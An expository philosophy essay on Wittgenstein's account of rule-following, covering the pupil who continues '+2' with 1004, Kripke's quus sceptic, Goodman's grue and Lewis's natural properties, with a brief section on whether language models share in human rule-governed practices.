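# Shared forms of life and natural reactions as the ground of agreement in following rules

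## Why people apply a rule alike: the question and its terms

Rule-following, a topic in the philosophy of language and mind, concerns what it is to apply a rule correctly and how people who learned a rule from a handful of examples come to agree about new cases. A child who has practised addition on small numbers can add large ones she has never met, and she will nearly always reach the same answer as her classmates. Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) gave the problem the form in which philosophers still discuss it. His answer, very roughly, is that people apply rules alike because they respond alike. They share reactions that nobody taught them, have had similar training, and live in similar ways. On his view, neither the rule nor an objective similarity between the cases (one that holds whatever any creature finds alike) settles the next step by itself.

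"Rule" here covers the use of words as well as regulations and arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives two examples. Someone who writes 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 under the rule "add 2" continues correctly with 12, 14, 16 and incorrectly with 13, 19, 20. Someone who means blue by "blue" applies the word correctly to a US postbox and incorrectly to a ripe tomato. Both people apply something they already grasp to a new case, and both can get it wrong. So a puzzle about number series also applies to nearly every word in the language.

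### Following a rule and merely fitting it

Two cars stand at a red light. One driver saw the light and braked. The other driver's engine died, and his car happened to roll to a halt at the line. Both cars' behaviour fits the rule "stop at red", but only the first driver followed it. If she had rolled over the line, she would have made a mistake and could have recognised it as one, whereas an engine failure that carried the other car over the line would not have been a mistake in applying the rule.

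Intuitively, she had an intention that he lacked. *What Is It to Follow a Rule?* starts from this intuitive account, on which a person follows a rule if and only if she intends to act in accordance with it and then acts on that intention. The account seems right about the driver, but it faces two difficulties. First, a rule may require more than any intention could contain, since "add 2" covers infinitely many steps and nobody has thought of more than a few of them. This worry comes from the American philosopher Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein. The second difficulty, which Paul Boghossian pressed, is a regress. To act on a general intention, one has to work out what it requires here and now, and that looks like following another rule.

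Wittgenstein puts the weight elsewhere, on custom. A person goes by a signpost, he writes in §198 (the book consists of short numbered remarks), only in so far as people make regular use of signposts. He adds that there could not have been just one occasion in history on which one person followed a rule, and that thinking one is following a rule is not the same as following it. (The older English translation has "obeying" a rule.)

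In §237, Wittgenstein imagines a man who runs one leg of a pair of compasses along a line while the other leg draws a second line. As he goes, he opens and closes the compasses, apparently with great precision, and he watches the original line the whole time as if it were guiding him. But the people watching him see no regularity in how he opens and closes the compasses, and they cannot learn his way of doing it. Wittgenstein suggests that perhaps they would say the line seems to intimate to him which way to go, but they would not call it a rule. The man may be concentrating sincerely, but he has no technique that someone else could learn and use to spot his mistakes.

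### The claim in outline

The central discussion runs from §185 to §242. It opens with a pupil who has learned to add 2, writes 1004 after 1000, and believes he has gone on in the same way. Wittgenstein uses this case to argue that a rule does not by itself settle how it should be applied, because a learner can take any further explanation in an unexpected way too. Telling him to do "the same" does not help either. Wittgenstein remarks in §225 that the uses of the words "rule" and "same" are interwoven, so someone who is unsure what the rule requires next will be just as unsure what would count as doing the same. Anyone who keeps asking for reasons eventually reaches what Wittgenstein calls bedrock, where the reasons for applying the rule in this way run out and one simply acts.

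But then why do people all act the same way when they have no reasons left? Hacker (2015), in *Forms of Life*, quotes a manuscript in which Wittgenstein asks himself almost exactly this question and answers, "Through training, drill and the forms of our lives." In the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein expands this answer with four things.

Natural reactions are the responses people have without instruction or reasoning, such as looking where a hand points. Training means teaching by example, practice, encouragement and correction, and it does not rely on the learner's already understanding an explanation. In §208 the teacher continues a row of dots, the pupil does the same after him, and the teacher holds him back or lets him go on. Wittgenstein insists that a teacher who works this way does not communicate less than he knows himself. He denies that the teacher has a fuller understanding in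 his head that the examples only hint at.

There is also agreement in judgments, which means that people give the same verdicts in particular cases as well as accepting the same definitions. And there are stable facts of nature, so general that nobody mentions them. In §142, Wittgenstein gives the example of a shopkeeper who weighs a lump of cheese to determine its price. He says this procedure would lose its point if lumps of cheese frequently grew or shrank for no obvious reason.

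Hertzberg (2007), in *Very General Facts of Nature*, divides the facts on which language depends into those about the surroundings and those about the speakers. That lumps of cheese don't swell and shrink at random is a fact about the surroundings. That people in pain groan and grimace is a fact about the speakers, and without it ordinary talk about pain would fail, as weighing would if cheese were unsteady. Hertzberg also thinks Wittgenstein was too cautious in saying that weighing would then "lose its point", which suggests that shopkeepers could still weigh cheese, only uselessly. If lumps changed size at random, there would be no difference between weighing one correctly and incorrectly, so nothing a shopkeeper did with the balance would be weighing cheese. Hertzberg seems to be right. If so, there is a rule for weighing cheese only if cheese stays steady.

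The question "Why do people apply a rule alike?" can be about causes or about what makes the shared application the right one. Wittgenstein keeps the two apart. When he says that he reacts to a signpost as he does because of his training, he has an objector reply that this gives only a causal connection, and he answers by pointing to the custom of using signposts. Other philosophers do want a causal explanation. Pettit (2023), in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, starts from how conditioning can sensitise even a simple animal to the instances of a class, and adds two practices common across the human species, joint action and teaching. Such an account might be correct in every detail about how people come to converge and still leave open what makes a step right or wrong.

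### Three people measure a table

Of the four parts, agreement in judgments is the surprising one, because one would expect communication to need only agreement about what words mean. Wittgenstein concedes in §242 that this requirement may sound "queer".

Suppose three people measure the same table. They all accept that a centimetre is a hundredth of a metre, lay a tape along the edge and read off the number. They get 142, 142 and 143 cm. This still counts as measuring, and the third result can be recognised as odd. The third person can look again, notice that the tape sagged, and correct her figure. Or all three can settle for "about 142".

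Now suppose that they get 142, 87 and 310, and that the results vary this much with every table and on every repetition. The definition of a centimetre has not changed, but nobody can tell who made a mistake, because measuring again only produces another scatter. A carpenter could not cut a tabletop to order, and a customer could not complain that it came out too short. People would soon stop measuring, although everyone could still recite the definition. The practice would lapse whether the trouble lay in the surroundings, with tables changing size, or in the speakers, with each person reading the tape in a private way.

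On Hacker's account, to agree on a rule is to agree on what counts as acting in accord with it. People who point to a ruler and agree that it is one metre long have therefore agreed on nothing unless they also agree on how to lay it against things. They must also largely agree on the results of measuring, or they no longer agree on the definition either. Williams (2024), in *The Bridge from Language to Mind*, compares this with the metal bar in Paris that once served as the standard metre. The bar could serve as a standard only because it was rigid, and on her reading language depends on shared judgments in a similar way. She allows that the comparison is loose, since judgments are not as fixed as steel.

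Wittgenstein describes the agreement needed only as "a certain constancy", and Hacker describes it as a widespread but indeterminate consensus. This vagueness seems harmless, because there is no reason to expect one threshold for every practice. A disagreement of one centimetre doesn't matter to someone buying a table but would be absurd in a watchmaker's workshop.

The three measurers do not decide the table's length by agreeing on it. In §241 an objector accuses Wittgenstein of letting human agreement decide what is true and false, and he answers that people agree in the language they use, which is not agreement in opinions. The measurers can argue about whether this table is 142 or 143 cm long, and one of them can be right even if the other two disagree. Their general agreement provides a practice in which "142 cm" has a meaning definite enough to argue over.

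### "Form of life" and "natural history"

The agreement Wittgenstein has in mind in §241 is agreement in "form of life". The phrase is famous, though he uses it only three times in the main text. In §19, after mentioning a language that consists only of orders and reports in battle, he writes that to imagine a language means to imagine a form of life. In §23 he says that speaking a language is part of an activity, or of a form of life, and lists examples that include giving orders, guessing riddles, translating and praying. The third use is in §241, in his reply to the objector.

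There are a few more uses in the text that earlier editions printed as Part II, and in the manuscripts. Hacker argues that none of them is technical. *Lebensform* was a common German word, in circulation since about 1800. An anatomist used it in describing how crocodiles depend on their environment, and a Viennese writer used it in the title of a 1905 book about manners, covering salons, dining and travel. On Hacker's account, Wittgenstein adopted an ordinary word, and what matters is the larger view behind it, that speaking is something people do in the course of living together. Hacker also doubts that anyone could coherently imagine the battle language, since it is unclear whether these people cook and hunt in silence, or how they teach the orders. He thinks this doubt, if anything, supports Wittgenstein's point, because the trouble in imagining the language is trouble in imagining the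 life around it.

In this report, a form of life means the shared activities and responses within which people use a language. Scholars dispute whether it is biological, cultural or both, and whether human beings have one form of life or many. Moyal-Sharrock (2016), in *Wittgenstein on Forms of Life, Patterns of Life and Ways of Living*, concludes that Wittgenstein meant the phrase in both the singular and the plural.

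Wittgenstein also uses the companion phrase "natural history." In §25 he writes that commanding, questioning, recounting and chatting belong to human natural history as much as walking, eating and drinking do. In §415 he describes his whole procedure as supplying remarks on the natural history of human beings, remarks that nobody has doubted and that escape notice because the facts are always in front of everyone. He later qualified this in a passage that Hertzberg sets beside §415, where he denies that he is doing natural history because he can just as well invent one for his purposes. This is why so many of the cases in this literature are imaginary. Imagining a people who weigh or count strangely can show which facts the ordinary practice depends on.

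### Systems without a human upbringing

Wittgenstein could assume that his pupils had bodies and childhoods much like their teacher's, but a language model has neither a body nor a childhood. It is a large network of numerical units whose connections have adjustable strengths. Developers first train it to predict text. The network assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that could come next in a passage, and the training procedure adjusts the connection strengths slightly to make the writer's actual continuation more probable. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the developers train the network further. People or automatic checkers score its replies, and the procedure makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely.

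A current model asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 will write 12, 14, 16. This is output agreement, which means giving the answers that other people give, whatever explains the match. Taking part means giving answers that others may hold to the rule, and being able to correct and be corrected. Output agreement isn't enough to show taking part, since a good tape measure matches other tape measures without taking part in measuring. The woman who got 143 was taking part, and part of what showed it was that she looked again.

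Wittgenstein's remarks leave it unclear whether a language model takes part in a shared practice or only produces the same answers. In §157 he imagines trainers who use human beings "or creatures of some other kind" as reading-machines, and he says that whether such a pupil can read depends on how the pupil reacts to written signs, not on any inner mechanism. This seems to allow that a model could take part. In §207, though, he imagines people whose speech has no regular connection with what they do, and he declines to call it a language. A model's words connect very regularly with other words, but they connect with tables and cheese largely through the people who wrote the text and grade the answers, and those people already agreed with one another before the training began. The model's agreement could therefore be called borrowed, but a child's agreement also comes from her elders, and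 it is not obvious what more she does that makes her a participant.

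## The pupil who writes 1004 after 1000: what fixes the next step

The pupil in Wittgenstein's §185 has mastered the natural numbers by the usual criteria. His teacher has also taught him other series, so that at the order "+n" he writes 0, n, 2n, 3n and so on. They have done exercises, and she has tested him on numbers up to 1000. When she asks him to continue the "+2" series past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012.

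The teacher tells the pupil to look at what he has done, but he doesn't understand. She says he was supposed to add two, and points to how the series began. He agrees about how it began, but says he thought this was how he was meant to continue. In a variant, he points to the numbers and says he went on in the same way. Wittgenstein remarks that it would be no use now to ask "But can't you see?" and repeat the old examples. Perhaps, he suggests, this person naturally understands the order as others would understand an order to add 2 as far as 1000, then 4 up to 2000 and then 6 up to 3000, with the steps growing in the same way after that. Someone might just as naturally respond to pointing by looking from fingertip to wrist.

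The pupil writes his numbers in a regular pattern, without carelessness or guessing, and would presumably write the same ones tomorrow. Nearly everyone wants to say that he is wrong, and Wittgenstein does not deny it, but it is hard to say what makes him wrong. It would have to be something that requires 1002 and that the pupil could not just as well interpret as requiring 1004.

### The examples and the formula

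The examples do not fix the next step, because every number that the pupil and the teacher wrote up to 1000 fits both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1000 and then add 4". The teacher could add examples from above 1000, which would rule out this pupil's way of going on but not that of another pupil who changes at 5000.

A little algebra shows how general the trouble is. In §213 an objector says that the first part of a series obviously admits of various interpretations, for instance by algebraic expressions. Wittgenstein doesn't work out a case, but one is easy to construct. Take the series 2, 4, 6, 8. The expression that comes to mind for the nth number is 2n. Now consider

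2n + k(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)/24,

where k can be any number at all. When n is 1, 2, 3 or 4, one of the brackets is zero, so the whole product vanishes and only 2n remains. When n is 5, the brackets are 4, 3, 2 and 1, which multiply to 24. Dividing by 24 leaves k, so the fifth number is 10 + k.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
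| k = 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 17 | 29 |
| k = 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 13 | 27 | 59 |
| k = −10 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 0 | −38 | −136 |

With k = 994, the number after 8 is 1004. A teacher who supplies 10 as a fifth example forces k to be 0, but then a longer formula, with an extra bracket (n − 5) and 120 in place of 24, leaves the sixth number just as open. This never stops. After the five hundred examples from 2 to 1000, a formula with five hundred brackets and k = 2 gives 1004 next. (It then gives 2006, where the pupil writes 1008, but one more term of the same sort corrects that.)

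The pupil has no such formula in his head. The algebra shows only that a finite list of examples fits infinitely many continuations, so the list can't rule out his.

Giving the pupil the formula in place of the examples would not fix the next step, because he still has to use its signs, and he learned to use "+2" from examples that fit both continuations. In §190 Wittgenstein imagines someone who writes "x!2", a sign nobody else knows. We tell him that if he means x² he gets one value, and if he means 2x he gets another. "+2" seems different only because everyone has been taught to use it, and the pupil had the same lessons.

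In §189, Wittgenstein imagines someone asking whether the algebraic formula doesn't then determine the steps. He answers that the question contains a mistake, and he distinguishes two things it might mean. It might be about people who are trained so that they all work out the same value of y from y = x² when they put in the same x. In that sense, the order "add 3" completely determines every step *for these people*. Others might not know what to do on receiving the order, or might each react with perfect certainty but in a different way. The question might also be about types of formula, since y = x² yields a single y for each x and y ≠ x² doesn't. The pupil can agree that "+2" is the type that yields exactly one next number and still think that number is 1004.

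Having the pupil count objects can expose a slip, but it can't settle a disagreement about what "+2" meant. The pupil knows the natural numbers, so the teacher can put 1000 sheep in a field, let in two more, and have him count them. Counting one by one, he gets 1002, which conflicts with the 1004 in his series. Many pupils would then change their answer, which would show that they had merely slipped. But Wittgenstein's pupil can agree that there are 1002 sheep and still hold that "+2", past 1000, was never an order to say how many there are when two more arrive. The check shows that his series is useless for counting sheep in pairs, but he and the teacher still disagree about whether the teacher was asking for a series with that use.

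### What the teacher meant

In §186 Wittgenstein considers whether the teacher can settle the next step by appealing to what she meant. His objector says that the right step is the one that accords with the order as it was meant. Wittgenstein asks whether she also meant the pupil to write 1868 after 1866, 100036 after 100034, and so on for infinitely many cases. She can't have thought of each of them, so she says she meant something general, that he should write the next number but one after every number he wrote, and that all the particular steps follow from this. But the pupil also has to apply the phrase "the next number but one", and what follows from it at 1000 is the point at issue.

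The teacher may insist that she already knew, when she gave the order, that 1002 comes after 1000. Wittgenstein doesn't doubt this, but in §187 he takes it to mean roughly that she would have answered "1002" if someone had asked her then. He compares her claim to a man's claim that he would have jumped in if someone had fallen into the water. The man may be telling the truth even though no jump took place in him beforehand. The pupil can make a matching claim, since he would have answered "1004" if someone had asked him during the lessons what comes after 1000.

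People want meaning to settle every step in advance. In §188, Wittgenstein describes this as the idea that the mind flew ahead and took all the steps before anyone reached them on paper. A few remarks later, he finds a similar idea in how people think about machines. When someone looks at a drawing of a machine, the machine's future movements can seem to be there already, like things in a drawer that one only has to take out. Yet the parts of a real machine can bend, break off or melt. People who use the drawing as a symbol for a certain way of moving rightly ignore such accidents. The movement then looks more definite than any real machine's, but that definiteness comes from how people have learned to derive movements from drawings.

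The same two options apply to the teacher's state of mind when she gave the order. If it is like a real machine, it causes her to write certain numbers, and on a bad day it might cause her to write 1004. If it is supposed to guarantee 1002 whatever happens to her, it is like the drawing, which someone has to know how to read.

For Wittgenstein, the teacher did mean the pupil to write 1002 after 1000. In §190 he says that the criterion for how someone means a formula is, for example, the way people always use it and were taught to use it. In §197 he asks how a person who intends to play chess can intend all the rules at once, and he finds the connection between the intention and the rules in the list of rules, the teaching of the game and the everyday practice of playing it. So what makes it true that the teacher meant 1002 is partly a background of lessons and custom, which she can't give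 the pupil as one more instruction.

### An intuition, or a further interpretation

In §213 Wittgenstein questions whether an intuition at each step could guide the pupil. If intuition is an inner voice, he asks, how does the pupil know how to obey it, and how does he know that it isn't misleading him? A voice that can guide him right can also guide him wrong. The pupil may hear a voice that says "1004", or he may hear "add two" as the teacher does but understand it differently. §214 adds that if he needs an intuition to continue 1 2 3 4, he also needs one to continue 2 2 2 2. Even the constant series can be continued in different ways, absurd as that sounds, since someone could take 2 2 2 2 as the start of 2 2 2 2 3 3 3 3.

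Intuition would also be the wrong kind of help. In §232 Wittgenstein contrasts following a rule with following an inspiration. Someone who follows an inspiration waits for direction and can't require anyone else to go the same way. In §233 Wittgenstein imagines children who calculate, each in his own way, by listening to an inner voice, and says this would be like composing. It is hard to see how a teacher could mark their answers right or wrong.

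So the teacher tries explaining in more words. The pupil can take these in his own way too, and they can have gaps that even an ordinary reader misses. Wittgenstein's own wording of how the pupil understands the order has such a gap. Steps of 4 lead exactly from 1000 to 2000, but steps of 6 from 2000 reach 2996 and then 3002. The wording leaves open whether someone adding 6 "up to 3000" should write 3002, or write 3000 and change to steps of 8. Another sentence would settle that, but someone would have to apply that sentence too.

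In §198, Wittgenstein writes that an interpretation "hangs in the air along with what it interprets", and that interpretations by themselves do not determine meaning. He then presents a paradox in §201. If every action fits the rule on some interpretation, the rule singles out no action as the one to take. Every action also breaks the rule on another interpretation, so there would be neither accord nor conflict. Kripke used this passage to develop a sceptic who asks why the answer to 68 + 57 should be 125 rather than 5. Baker and Hacker (2009), in *Wittgenstein: Rules, Grammar and Necessity*, reject Kripke's reading, and the next paragraph supports them, because there Wittgenstein calls the paradox a misunderstanding.

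Wittgenstein's argument is best taken as a reduction to absurdity. Suppose that grasping a rule always consisted in interpreting it. An interpretation is another expression of the rule, so it would need interpreting too, and so on without end. Nobody would ever arrive at an action that the rule permits or forbids. But people follow and break rules every day, so the supposition must be false. Wittgenstein concludes that there is a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that it shows itself in what people call following the rule and going against it in actual cases. He proposes to keep the word "interpretation" for replacing one expression of a rule with another. On this usage, someone interprets the order "+2" by replacing it with "write the next number but one", but not by simply writing 1002.

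### The reply from objective similarity

A critic can accept all of this and still object that it leaves out the obvious fact that the pupil did something *different* at 1000. He added 2 to get from 998 to 1000, but 4 to get from 1000 to 1004. The critic says these steps are different whatever the pupil finds natural.

A puzzle about colours by the American philosopher Nelson Goodman shows what the critic has to establish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines grue things as those that are green up to a chosen time t and blue from then on. If t lies in the future, all the emeralds examined so far fit "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well, though the two claims differ about what colour emeralds will be after t. "Grue" seems contrived because its definition mentions a time. But suppose that some people grew up with "grue" and with "bleen", which applies to things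 that are blue before t and green from then on. They would have to explain "green" as "grue before t and bleen from then on", so for them "green" would be the word whose definition mentions a time.

The same reversal applies to the pupil. Suppose that past 1000 he doubles the number in every order of the form "+n", so that at "+1" he goes up in steps of 2. To get our even numbers from him, someone would have to say "add 2 up to 1000, then add 1 up to 2000". To him, we are the ones who change what we are doing. The critic therefore needs a similarity that does not depend on which words or operations someone started with.

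The pupil's case is harder than Goodman's puzzle in one way. After t, anyone can look at an emerald and see what colour it is, but nothing that happens after 1000 will reveal in the same way which rule the order given to the pupil expressed. According to Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds: Rosy Dawn, Scholastic Twilight*, Goodman concluded that some kinds are relevant for this or that purpose, and that one can say nothing more general.

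Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, connected the puzzle with what he called "an innate flair that we have for natural kinds". People find green things alike and grue things unlike before anyone teaches them to. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. To learn a word, a learner has to find the occasions for using it alike, and also the different utterances of it. A learner without some sense of similarity could not begin. In a passage that Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reproduces, Quine counts this sense among our animal endowments. He says it is presumably a product of natural selection, insofar as it fits regularities in nature and yields reasonable success in prediction. Standards from scientific theory later replace it for some purposes, as when people stop classing whales with fish.

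This explains well why teachers so rarely meet a pupil like the one in §185. But the explanation is causal, and in the pupil's case it supports Wittgenstein. Quine describes the animal sense of similarity as subjective, and selection may have left almost everyone with one such sense and the pupil with another. The pupil's would be unusual and probably bad for survival, but it doesn't follow that 1004 violates the order.

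To find a similarity that holds whoever is speaking, the critic has to turn to *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), by the American metaphysician David Lewis. Lewis began from an argument of Hilary Putnam's. As long as a theory is consistent and the world isn't too small, there are countless ways to assign things to the theory's words that make it true. Saying more about what one means only adds sentences to the theory, and these too can be true in countless ways. Yet words do have fairly definite meanings. Lewis argued that something other than what speakers say or think must therefore narrow the choice, and he looked for it in the things they talk about. Some things and properties are better candidates for being meant than others, and he called the better ones more eligible.

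The word "Bruce", for example, could stand for a certain cat or for the cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind him. The cat is the more eligible referent because density and chemical composition change abruptly at his edges but not at the edges of the chunk. Eligibility thus depends on what Lewis called natural properties. He remarked that if "property" covers every way of sorting things, then properties carve reality at the joints "and everywhere else as well" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics*). He held that a few properties, such as having unit charge, are perfectly natural and that the others are natural to a greater or lesser degree, with green more natural than grue.

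Lewis applied this to a bent form of addition from Kripke's book, which matches addition for small numbers and yields 5 beyond a certain bound. The naive response is that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, while the bent operation means doing something different. An ordinary person has no intention to do different things in different cases, so she intends to add. Lewis thought this response was correct, provided that one has a theory of properties to support its use of "same". The bent operation is "worse by a disjunction", since its description needs an *or*. A person *can* intend it, for instance because she has decided to tease philosophers, but then she has to say or think something that counts against plain addition. Otherwise, addition is the default interpretation.

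On this account, the teacher's order was to add 2, and she didn't need anything in her mind that excluded the way the pupil took it. Some extra sign, such as a remark about what happens at 1000, would have been needed for the order to mean what he took it to mean. Lewis denied that this depends on our having a taste for natural properties. He thought a presumption in favour of natural properties was part of what it is for a thought to have content.

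Some rivals are less obviously disjunctive. The polynomial contains no *or*, and even the pupil's rule fits into one line: to the last number x, add 2(1 + ⌊x/1000⌋), where the half-brackets mean dropping everything after the decimal point. Lewis could reply that these formulas are longer than "add 2". To stop the speaker of "grue" from disputing how to measure length, he could use a proposal he made about laws of nature, that we compare theories only when their basic vocabulary stands for perfectly natural properties. But he admitted that what simplicity is remains an unsolved problem, and it is hard to know which operations on numbers, if any, belong in such a vocabulary.

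A more basic doubt is whether the ranking exists at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* describes the view that talk of more and less natural properties mistakenly projects contingent human concerns onto the world. If that view is right, what Lewis calls eligibility is just our own sense of similarity. This doubt doesn't refute Lewis, but it shows that his answer to the pupil depends on a large metaphysical claim.

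### "Same" and the rails

Wittgenstein anticipates the protest underlying Lewis's theory in §215, where his objector asks, "But isn't the same at least the same?" A thing's identity with itself seems to leave no room for different interpretations. Wittgenstein asks how to apply what one thing shows to the case of two things. The steps from 998 to 1000 and from 1000 to 1002 are between different numbers, so to call them the same, one must say in what respect.

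In §226, someone works out the series 1, 3, 5, 7 from the formula 2x + 1 and wonders whether he is doing the same thing every time or something different. Wittgenstein compares him to a person who promises every day, "Tomorrow I will come and see you". She uses the same words each time but promises a visit on a different day, so the answer to whether she is saying the same thing easily shifts. There seems to be no general answer, and nobody needs one without a particular purpose for asking.

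A teacher can still say "Look, I always do the same thing" and go through a few steps (§223). But the pupil learned what counts as "the same" in this exercise when he learned the rule, so he and the teacher disagree about what is "the same" at exactly the steps where they disagree about "+2".

Lewis could accept that people learn "same" and "rule" together, and add that the likeness they learn to talk about was there all along. Wittgenstein's remarks on rails are a stronger challenge to Lewis's theory. In §218 Wittgenstein describes the idea that the beginning of a series is the visible section of rails laid invisibly to infinity. In §219 he asks how it would help if something like this were really the case.

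Suppose that objective similarity lays such rails, and that they run from 1000 to 1002. The pupil at 1000 sees just what he saw before. He is confident that the rails run to 1004, the teacher is equally confident that they run to 1002, and neither can see the hidden part to check. To use the rails, each would have to take the visible part as showing where the rest goes, but the examples were already supposed to show that. Wittgenstein keeps the picture as a symbolic description of how following a rule strikes him, as leaving him no choice about the next step. In §221 he calls this description mythological.

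### Fixing what is meant without guiding anyone

Reiland (2024), in *Rule-Following II*, reports a recent counterpart to the rails argument. The philosopher Merino-Rajme objects that facts about naturalness are not accessible to speakers and so can't guide them in using words. Reiland agrees with her about guidance but denies that this refutes Lewis. A person who uses a word is typically doing something on purpose, and an account of how she does it should make sense of what guides her. But representing the world can't always be something a person does on purpose, because acting on purpose already requires her to represent what she is doing. Lewis was mainly asking what gives thoughts their content, and the answer may involve facts that the thinker has no access to. Similarly, the law may determine who inherits what under a will even if the person who wrote it never read the law.

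I think this rejoinder is sound as far as it goes.

"How would it help?" is a good question to ask someone who hopes the rails will show him where to go. It has less force against someone who wants only a fact about what the teacher's order required, whether or not anybody could consult that fact. So the remark about rails does not prove that objective similarity plays no part in what a rule requires. If Lewis is right about natural properties, the pupil misunderstood the order, even though he was sincere.

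Even then, similarity alone wouldn't settle the matter. Lewis's interpretations also have to fit what people do and are disposed to do, and he allowed that a poor fit could outweigh eligibility. If everyone wrote 1004 after 1000 and corrected those who wrote 1002, his theory would presumably have to assign "+2" a different meaning. A popular summary of his view, that meaning is use plus naturalness, includes both parts, but *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* treats it as a fallible heuristic rather than his theory.

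The rejoinder also doesn't answer the question about guidance. Reiland acknowledges this, since he holds that the question of what gives thoughts their content is only analogous to the problem of following a rule. He illustrates that problem with an example from Boghossian. Someone intends to answer every email as soon as she receives it. When an email arrives, she seems to reason from her intention and the fact that she has just received this email to the conclusion that she should answer it now. But if such reasoning itself follows a rule, such as "from *if C, do A* and *C*, conclude *do A*", she faces the regress that Boghossian raised against the intuitive account of rule-following. Naturalness might ensure that her intention is about emails and not about some gerrymandered class of things, but she would still have to get from the intention to this particular reply.

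### Where the reasons run out

Suppose someone now questions the teacher as persistently as she questioned the pupil. If asked why she wrote 1002, she can say that the order was to add 2. If asked why adding 2 to 1000 gives 1002, she can count on from 1000, "1001, 1002". But if asked why *that* is counting on by two, she can only repeat herself. Wittgenstein says in §211 that his reasons will soon give out, and that he will then act without reasons. In §217 he compares this to digging. When he has exhausted the justifications, he has reached bedrock and his spade turns, and he is inclined to say, "This is simply what I do."

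That does not show that the teacher's 1002 was arbitrary and so no better than 1004, because whether a step is right is a separate question from whether the person who takes it can give a reason for it. A child who says that 12 comes after 10 in the series of even numbers is right, even if all she can add is "it just does". If the exercise was to add 2, someone who defends 13 with an ingenious polynomial is still wrong.

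The teacher has not been careless either. If every step needed a reason, and applying that reason were a further step that needed its own reason, nobody could meet the demand, so failing to meet it doesn't show a fault in this step. Reasons are appropriate when there is a definite doubt, such as whether she skipped a line or misread a figure, and then she can give them. In a bracketed remark in §217, Wittgenstein observes that people sometimes demand definitions for the sake of their form, and he compares such a definition to an ornamental coping that supports nothing. The demand for one more reason at bedrock seems to be of this kind.

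Wittgenstein grants in §213 that a doubt about writing 10 after 8 was possible in certain circumstances, but says this does not mean that he did doubt, or even could. So the algebra does not show that a person who writes 10 has passed over a doubt. Someone taking an intelligence test might reasonably wonder whether 2, 4, 6, 8 continues in an unexpected way, but a child practising her twos has nothing to wonder about, and she did not first choose 2n from a list of candidates. In the starker case of §212, Wittgenstein says that when someone he is afraid of orders him to continue the series, he acts quickly and with perfect certainty, and the lack of reasons does not trouble him.

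Wittgenstein sums up the point in §219 by saying that he follows the rule blindly. In context, this means that he does not choose. In §223 he adds that we are not on tenterhooks about what the rule will tell us next, because it always tells us the same. Philosophers disagree about how much this blindness excludes. As Reiland describes the debate, Boghossian takes Wittgenstein to be giving up the idea that accepting a rule is a state like an intention. Alexander Miller thinks that the remark excludes only an interpretation standing between the rule and the act. He proposes that the person with the emails passes from her intention to her reply by a causal transition that custom, practice and training sustain. Reiland finds this unsatisfying, because the person seems to take her intention and the arrival of the email as *supporting* the reply, and a causal transition leaves out that support.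 The objection has some force for the emails, but less for the number after 1000, where it is hard to find any premises from which the teacher infers 1002.

The pupil can also say "This is simply what I do." He has run out of reasons at the same point as the teacher, and 1004 seems as natural to him as 1002 does to her. If she is right and he is wrong, her confidence and reasons cannot be what makes her right, because he has the same confidence and has given the same reasons. Unlike him, she shares a practice of adding with other people, who also write 1002 and would correct her if she wrote 1004.

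## 68 + 57: whether a community's agreement makes an answer correct

If the teacher is right because she shares a practice of adding with people who also write 1002, the correct answer may seem to be just the one most people give. Readers have often found this view in Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the most widely discussed commentary on Wittgenstein's remarks about rules. Kripke denies that Wittgenstein held it, but his argument, which uses the simple sum 68 + 57, does give agreement a very large role.

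### Plus or quus

A woman has so far added only numbers smaller than 57. Someone now asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic asks why she is so sure that this answer fits what she used to mean by "plus". Perhaps she used to mean "quus", which Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, defines as follows:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

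x quus y = 5, in every other case

Kripke calls this operation quaddition. If it is what she meant, she has to answer 5 now to keep to her old meaning.

The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, he also grants the woman a faultless memory and access to every fact about her past behaviour and her mind. He only asks her which fact makes it true that she meant addition. Kripke admits the suggestion that she meant something else is "absolutely wild", but he thinks that if it is false, some fact about her ought to refute it. The problem also applies to what she means now, since the sceptic can ask tomorrow what she meant today.

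Her past sums, such as 20 + 30 = 50, don't help because they all fit both operations. She might say that she learned a general procedure of counting out two heaps, pushing them together and counting the lot. The sceptic will answer that by "count" she may have meant something that yields 5 whenever one of the heaps had 57 or more things in it, and the regress of interpretations begins again. She might point to a special feeling that comes with the word "plus", but Reiland reports Kripke's objection that she couldn't learn from any such experience what to do in new cases. The fact that addition is the simpler hypothesis doesn't help either, because the sceptic is asking what the hypothesis is about.

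The answer philosophers have discussed the most appeals to dispositions, or tendencies to respond in a certain way in given circumstances. Even before anyone asked, the woman was disposed to say 125 and not 5. Kripke's sceptic has three objections to this answer.

She has no disposition to add numbers so long that she would die before she finished reading them. The sceptic can therefore redefine quaddition so that it agrees with addition for every number she could manage and gives 5 beyond that. Simon Blackburn replied that an ordinary glass is disposed to break in endlessly many places, including Alpha Centauri, where nobody will ever take it, so perhaps the woman has a similarly extended disposition. Boghossian answered that the glass could break on Alpha Centauri without first changing, whereas the woman would need a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers. With that brain she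 would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody concludes from this that she has the ability to become world champion.

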